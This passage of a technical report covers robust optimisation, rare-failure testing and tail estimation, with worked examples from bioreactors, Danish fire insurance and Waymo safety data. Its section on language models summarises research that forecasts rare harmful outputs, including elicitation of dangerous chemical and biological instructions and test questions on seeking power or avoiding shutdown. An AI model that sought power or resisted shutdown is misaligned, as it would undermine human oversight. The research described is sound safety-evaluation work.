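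Papers define the chi-squared divergence differently, so anyone who copies a radius from one should check its definition first. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses (t − 1)², as this report does, while Duchi and Namkoong use half of that.

### Losses that the record does not contain

A divergence set centred on a record can change the probabilities of outcomes that have occurred, but it cannot add new outcomes. If B's record contains no disaster, every distribution in the set gives a steady gain of 0.2, whatever the radius.

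*Wasserstein* sets can include outcomes that have never been observed, because they measure how far probability has to move. Moving 1% of the probability from an index level of 100 to a level of 60 gives a distance of 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, whether or not the index has ever been at 60.

The fund described earlier writes a monthly put with a strike of 90 for a premium of 0.30. In the simplified case where the index ended every month on record at exactly 100, the fund's variance is zero. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.3, and a rule that the index cannot end below 60, the adversary moves 0.75% of the probability to 60, where the put pays out 30. The fund's mean gain then drops from 0.30 to about 0.08. At a radius of 0.4, the mean gain is zero. A reviewer can then report that the profit depends on a 40% monthly fall having a probability below 1%.

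Without the rule about 60, the worst case within the radius would be a small probability of the index falling to zero, and the fund would be insuring against a total collapse of the stock market. The distance measure also has to reflect consequences. If two situations are close under the designer's measure but have very different consequences, a small Wasserstein radius can miss the dangerous one.

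### What protection costs in practice

The performance lost by making a decision robust can be very different in operation from what it is on paper. In *ARRTOC*, Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz (2023) studied how to choose set points for industrial processes when the controllers can't hold them exactly. Their method compares the worst result for each set point over all the deviations the controller is likely to allow, and picks the set point whose worst result is best.

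In a simulated bioreactor, the set point with the highest calculated productivity was a biomass concentration of 9.0 kg per cubic metre. This was close to conditions that cause wash-out, in which the reactor loses its microorganisms and production stops. In preliminary simulations, the controller kept the concentration within about 1.0 of its set point, so the researchers used 1.0 as the size of the uncertainty set. The robust set point was 8.5. They also tried 8.0, which follows the usual rule of thumb of backing off by the full 1.0.

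All ten simulated runs at 9.0 ended in wash-out, and none did at 8.5 or 8.0. The robust set point gave 10% higher productivity than the naive back-off. Its predicted productivity was about 2% lower than at 9.0 (4.0 instead of 4.1 kg per cubic metre per hour), but production at 9.0 fell to zero in the simulations.

The 10% deserves some caution because, at steady state, the paper's equations give a difference of only about 5% between 8.5 and 8.0. The rest presumably comes from how the process responded to disturbances. An operator who happened to back off by 0.5 would also have found the robust set point without any optimisation, but the method provides a reason for choosing 0.5.

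A second simulation, of an evaporator with three control loops, shows how misleading the calculated cost of robustness can be. The calculated profit was $89 per second at the nominal optimum but, with the weakest of seven controllers, only $58 at the robust set point, a loss of 35%. However, the nominal set point lay exactly on three limits. The process kept crossing them, and the researchers counted profit as zero whenever it did. Simulated profit therefore averaged only $23 per second at the nominal set point, compared with $50 at the robust one.

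Protection can also leave the calculated objective unchanged. In a simple test problem, the highest point was on a narrow peak. When the controller could hold its target only to within 0.3, the robust method moved to a broader, lower peak. When the controller was accurate to 0.1, the robust and nominal answers were the same, and allowing for an error of 0.3 would have lowered the calculated objective by 14% with no benefit.

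### How large should the set be?

Critics of robust optimisation say that it is too cautious, that the size of the uncertainty set is arbitrary, and that real disasters come from outside the set. All three can be true of a particular design.

Excess caution usually comes from an uncertainty set that combines errors that cannot happen together. The budgeted set and the mixed controllers above address this. In sequential decisions, caution also depends on whether the adversary picks one wrong model for the whole episode or a new one at every step. The worst case is easier to compute when the model can change at every step, but caution then accumulates as it does with nested risk measures. A designer can check the set by having the solver output the worst case and showing it to somebody who knows the plant. If that person finds it absurd, the set is too large or has the wrong shape.

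The size of the set need not be arbitrary where there are measurements. Ahmed and colleagues based it on the controller's largest simulated deviations. For sets built from data, Duchi and Namkoong tie the radius to the required confidence. In their notation, ρ grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, so lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises ρ by about half. The "fusion" sets in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* combine constraints from several sources of information, which can rule out distributions that a single source would allow but makes the worst case harder to compute.

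For rare events, there may be no measurements to use. It is then better to work backwards and report how wrong the model would have to be to change the decision, as with the 5% for policy B and the 1% for the put writer. People who could not choose a chi-squared radius can often say whether a 1% chance of a 40% fall is believable.

The most serious objection is that conditions can fall outside the set. Even at its robust set points, the evaporator broke a limit about 10% of the time, compared with 40% to 70% at the nominal set point. The remaining violations probably occurred because the researchers had measured the controllers' deviations at a different set point, where the process behaved differently. They suggest adding a margin for this. Designers can also let the guarantee weaken gradually with distance from the set instead of ending at its boundary. The relative-entropy penalty does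 this for probabilities. It penalises large shifts from the nominal model without forbidding them, but it still gives no weight to an outcome that has zero probability under that model.

No radius helps if the designer chose the wrong error to guard against. The H-infinity controller above guards against a constant push and faster growth of deviations, but it is the least tolerant of the three controllers when the actuator is stronger than modelled. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the list of possible errors than on the solver. The list should come from maintenance records, near misses and the people who operate the system, and the designer should state which of its errors the uncertainty set leaves out.

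## Testing for rare failures before use

After choosing an objective, a risk measure and an uncertainty set, a designer still has to test how the finished system behaves, usually by running it many times and counting the failures. This works well for common failures, but a system can pass a thousand runs and still have a rare failure that makes it unacceptable.

### What a clean record proves

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Policy B, which loses 200 once in 1,000 trials on average, has a 78% chance of avoiding that loss for 250 trials and a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a policy with that rate has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without failing.

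By the *rule of three*, if a system completes n trials without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. If the designer fixes the fault, the earlier trials were run on a different system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

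Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

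Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even the low end is a large improvement. Researchers at IIHS, the American insurers' safety institute, made their own count in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* and found 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

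Waymo says deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison. Its figures also pool many software versions. Even if a new version had driven 27 million miles without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit on its death rate of about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the national rate for human drivers.

The comparison covers only surface streets, but Waymo's recent problems have been on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November California barred its cars from state freeways, and Waymo issued two more recalls, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts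 the number of cars at 4,488. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions or injuries, so a count of injuries would not have revealed it.

A clean record is more convincing when there was already good reason to trust the system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, raises this point against Kalra and Paddock's method, arguing that nobody would put a car on the road without taking many precautions first. Suppose a fault, if present, causes a failure once in 1,000 trials on average. An engineer who starts 90% sure that the fault is absent can be 96% sure after 1,000 clean trials, while one who starts at 50% reaches only 73%. The reviewer therefore has to examine the reasons for the initial confidence as well as the trials.

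### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Counting failures ignores how close the other trials came to failing. *Extreme value theory* uses the sizes of the largest losses on record to estimate the probability of even larger ones. For a wide range of distributions, the excess of a loss L over a high threshold u approximately follows the *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(L − u > x, given L > u) ≈ (1 + gx/s)^(−1/g).

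Here s sets the scale and g sets the shape. If g is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/s). If g is positive, the tail is a power law. Its variance is infinite if g is at least 1/2, and its mean is infinite if g is at least 1. The analyst estimates s and g from the losses above the threshold, then multiplies the formula by the fraction of all losses that exceed u.

McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied this to 2,156 Danish fires from 1980 to 1990 that each cost more than 1 million kroner. The table gives his results in millions of kroner.

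| Threshold | Fires above it | Shape g | One-in-1,000 loss | One-in-10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 | 129 | 603 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 | 147 | 770 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 | 122 | 524 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 | 103 | 477 |

A low threshold includes ordinary fires, which may follow a different pattern from extreme ones, while a high threshold leaves little data. McNeil thought a threshold between 4 and 10 was sensible, but the choice within that range changes the estimated one-in-10,000 loss by a factor of 2.5. Most of these fits also imply an infinite variance, so an insurer should not use the sample variance to set prices.

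Random error adds to this uncertainty. At a threshold of 10, the standard error of g is 0.14. Moving g by two standard errors in each direction, and adjusting s to match, gives a range of roughly 60 to 160 for the one-in-1,000 loss and 120 to 930 for the one-in-10,000 loss. Leaving out the largest fire lowers the one-in-1,000 estimate from 95 to 77 and the one-in-10,000 estimate from 306 to 201.

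Nobody has found a dependable automatic rule for choosing the threshold. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 methods and found none that was best for every distribution. They applied most of them to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. Estimates of the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years ranged from 48 to 348 mm, but methods that fitted the full formula above gave 108 to 125 mm. Simple checks can rule out some estimates. About 45 days on record had more than 48 mm of rain, so 48 mm can't be the 100-year level. According to *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023), intervals based on one threshold misstate the uncertainty, so its intervals also account for the choice of threshold.

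The method also needs moderately large losses that give some indication of the larger ones. Policy B has no such losses, so there is no tail to fit before its first loss of 200.

### Making failures common in simulation

A designer with a simulator can use *importance sampling*, which makes failures more likely in simulation and then corrects for the change. The designer draws each run from a *proposal*, a distribution under which failures are common, and weights it by its probability under the nominal model divided by its probability under the proposal.

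Suppose a machine fails only if three independent sensors all misread at once, and each misreads 10% of the time. The true failure probability is 0.1³, or 0.001. Under the proposal distribution, each sensor misreads half the time, so the machine fails in 12.5% of runs, and each failure has a weight of (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008. In 1,000 runs, the designer sees about 125 failures and estimates the probability as 125 × 0.008/1,000 = 0.001. This estimate is typically off by about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need around 140,000 runs to be as accurate.

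The estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal makes one kind of failure common and another too rare. Suppose a power cut, which has a probability of 0.0005, also stops the machine, and the proposal lowers that probability to 0.00001. Then 1,000 runs have a 99% chance of containing no power cut, in which case the estimate misses a third of the true risk but appears precise. If a power cut does occur, its average weight of 50 adds 0.05 to the estimate, which is over 30 times the true total risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

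Drawing half the runs from the nominal model and calculating the weights for the mixture is a simple way to keep every weight at or below 2. Weighting cannot correct errors in the nominal model, though. If the sensors actually misread 20% of the time, the machine fails from this cause eight times as often as estimated.

### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for inputs that make the system fail, without measuring how often they occur. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system, also takes probability into account. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances in a simulation. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for each improbable disturbance, so it looks for the most likely path to failure.

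Suppose an aircraft fails when three successive gusts add up to at least 6, and each gust is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. One gust of 6 would be enough, but three gusts of 2 are about 160,000 times as probable, so the search should find them. Finding them helps a designer, who might have dismissed a single gust of 6 as unrealistic. Many other combinations also add up to at least 6, so the search does not give the total probability of failure, which is 0.027% here.

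The designer can then use the result to choose a proposal distribution for importance sampling. If each gust is drawn with a mean of 2 instead of zero, about half the simulated flights fail, so the designer can estimate the 0.027% failure rate from far fewer flights.

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, because it may have varied the wrong inputs or stopped at a local optimum. A search can also raise false alarms by finding failures too rare to matter. Before relying on a search, a reviewer can plant a few faults in a copy of the system and see whether the search finds them.

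### Scenarios for events without data

Some events are absent from the record and too complicated to simulate with believable probabilities. Analysts use a *stress test* to work out what would happen if one occurred. McNeil suggests adding invented losses to the historical record. Adding one fire loss of 350 million kroner, when the largest real one was 263 million, raised his estimate of the one-in-10,000 loss from 306 million to 469 million.

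Past disasters are a good source of scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are good evidence of how the software handles the ways people crash, but they provide little evidence about mistakes that people seldom make, such as driving into a closed freeway lane.

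Scenarios should also combine failures that have a common cause. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars blocking traffic. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should require proof that the company could handle an earthquake. An earthquake test might combine dark traffic lights with damaged roads, an overloaded mobile network and many emergency vehicles.

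People tend to choose test scenarios that their system can survive. A *reverse stress test* avoids this by starting from ruin and working backwards to the smallest event that would cause it. For the option-selling portfolio described earlier, that event is a 37% fall in the index. The reviewer can then ask whether anyone would rule out such a fall.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

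Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that behaviour nobody saw during development is therefore likely to become prominent in use. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would probably go unnoticed in testing but would occur 1,000 times in a billion queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this kind of calculation under three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts missing refusals and gibberish.

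Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than noting whether one response was harmful. For example, a query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 may have an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

They then forecast this probability for the worst query in a much larger set. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. This is extreme value theory with the shape g fixed at zero.

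For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. If the second measurement had been about three times lower, the last forecast would have been 0.3%, nearly six times lower.

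Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of rare failures on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the simpler method. If that average covers the same forecasts as the figure for accuracy within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The forecasts are therefore useful as warnings, but a low forecast is not enough to justify release.

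The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability. Those probabilities were easier to measure, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in open-ended use. Their largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries.

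Other researchers have tried to measure the small probabilities more cheaply. In early work on small models, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found importance sampling more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal output scores, and both better than plain sampling. Several methods from 2026 go further:

- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling, with a deliberately "unaligned" model as the proposal.
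- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically move the sampling effort towards half-written responses that look more likely to end in failure, and found this more efficient and reliable than plain sampling.
- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. Six steps with a probability of 10% each make a one-in-a-million event.

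The last of these also proposes a better way to score estimates. If the true probability of failure is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a tiny squared error, although it could lead a developer to ignore a thousand failures per billion queries. A logarithmic score would give the same estimate an infinite error. The proposed score stays finite and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

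### Failures that these methods miss

**The world can change after the test.** All the estimates above assume that future conditions resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Waymo's current cities have little snow, so its record there is poor evidence of how its cars would perform in a snowy city. The system can change too. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes the American road-safety regulator's investigation of Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. The regulator found that most of the reported incidents came after a software fix. More driving could account for some of that increase, so investigators need the rate per mile as well as the count. Monitoring during use can reveal such changes, and Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation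 probability among real queries.

Failures can happen together. During a San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some stopped and sent staff a request for confirmation. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and added to the congestion. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, and staff can help 30 at once. If the cars need help independently, the chance that more than 30 need it at once is below one in ten million. If a blackout also makes 300 cars need help together for one hour in 10,000, the average number needing help at once rises only from 10 to 10.03, but staff can't keep up during that hour.

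When trials depend on one another, a test also provides less evidence than the number of trials suggests. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 trials over 30 days, and the system fails only in weather that occurs on one day in 1,000. The test has a 97% chance of missing the fault because it samples only 30 days of weather.

**Tests may miss a failure because nobody looked for it.** A search varies only the inputs its designers chose, and a simulator includes only the mechanisms its developers modelled. A harmful result can also go uncounted if the test does not define it as a failure. It helps to ask people outside the project to suggest failures to test for, and to record incidents that fit none of the existing categories.

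### Should anyone estimate the tail?

The writer and former options trader Nassim Taleb argues that for heavy-tailed losses, the probabilities of the worst events often cannot be estimated. Analysts have to infer the distribution from the data, but they cannot judge whether they have enough data without already knowing the distribution. The rarer the event, the larger the relative error in its estimated probability, and the more damage that error can do. Taleb therefore recommends limiting exposure so that the worst outcome is bearable whatever its probability. In a related argument about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman wrote in 2009 that if the evidence cannot rule out a sufficiently heavy tail, the possibility of catastrophe can dominate the expected cost.

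McNeil's results give this view some support. At a threshold of 20, the 95% interval for the shape parameter g extends above 1, so an infinite mean loss is consistent with the 36 largest fires in a good eleven-year record.

An insurer still has to decide whether to offer cover and what to charge. McNeil argues that extreme value theory cannot predict the future with certainty but, unlike an arbitrary curve, has a mathematical basis. His alternatives were worse. A lognormal and an ordinary Pareto distribution fitted to all the fires gave estimates of 239 and 1,453, respectively, for the one-in-10,000 loss. Limiting exposure also requires estimates, because buffers and reserve capacity cost money and somebody has to decide which risks justify the expense.

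The two approaches work well together. In the Danish data, estimates of the one-in-200 loss range only from 38 to 46 million kroner, and the record probably contains about ten losses at least that large, so an insurer can reasonably use these estimates. For rarer losses, it can cap what it pays. McNeil considered cover for the part of a loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. The estimated average payout nearly doubles from the most to the least favourable threshold, but no single fire can cost the insurer more than 150 million. Taleb's advice is most convincing where no such cap exists and a single loss could be ruinous.

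### Evidence to ask for

| Claim | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Testing produced no failures | The number of independent trials on this version, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and the number of failures that limit would allow over the planned period of use |
| Extreme value theory gives an acceptable worst loss | Estimates and intervals at several thresholds, and again without the largest loss |
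| Importance sampling gives a very low failure rate | The largest weights, the share of the estimate that comes from a few runs, and a repeat with a different proposal |
| A search found no failures | The inputs it could vary, the number of attempts, and how many planted faults it found |
| The system passed its stress tests | Who chose the scenarios, which failures they combined, and how much worse each scenario must get before the system fails |
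| A forecast predicts few failures in large-scale use | Earlier forecasts compared with what happened, including how often and how far they were too low |
| The developer has fixed a known fault | New trials of the fixed version, including variations on the situation that exposed the fault |

Waymo decides whether its cars are ready for the road using a *safety case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Reviewers in other fields can also ask for one. It should list the causes that could make many units fail together, and state the largest possible loss if the estimated probabilities are ten times too low. It should also name the person who can stop the system and the observations that would require them to stop it.
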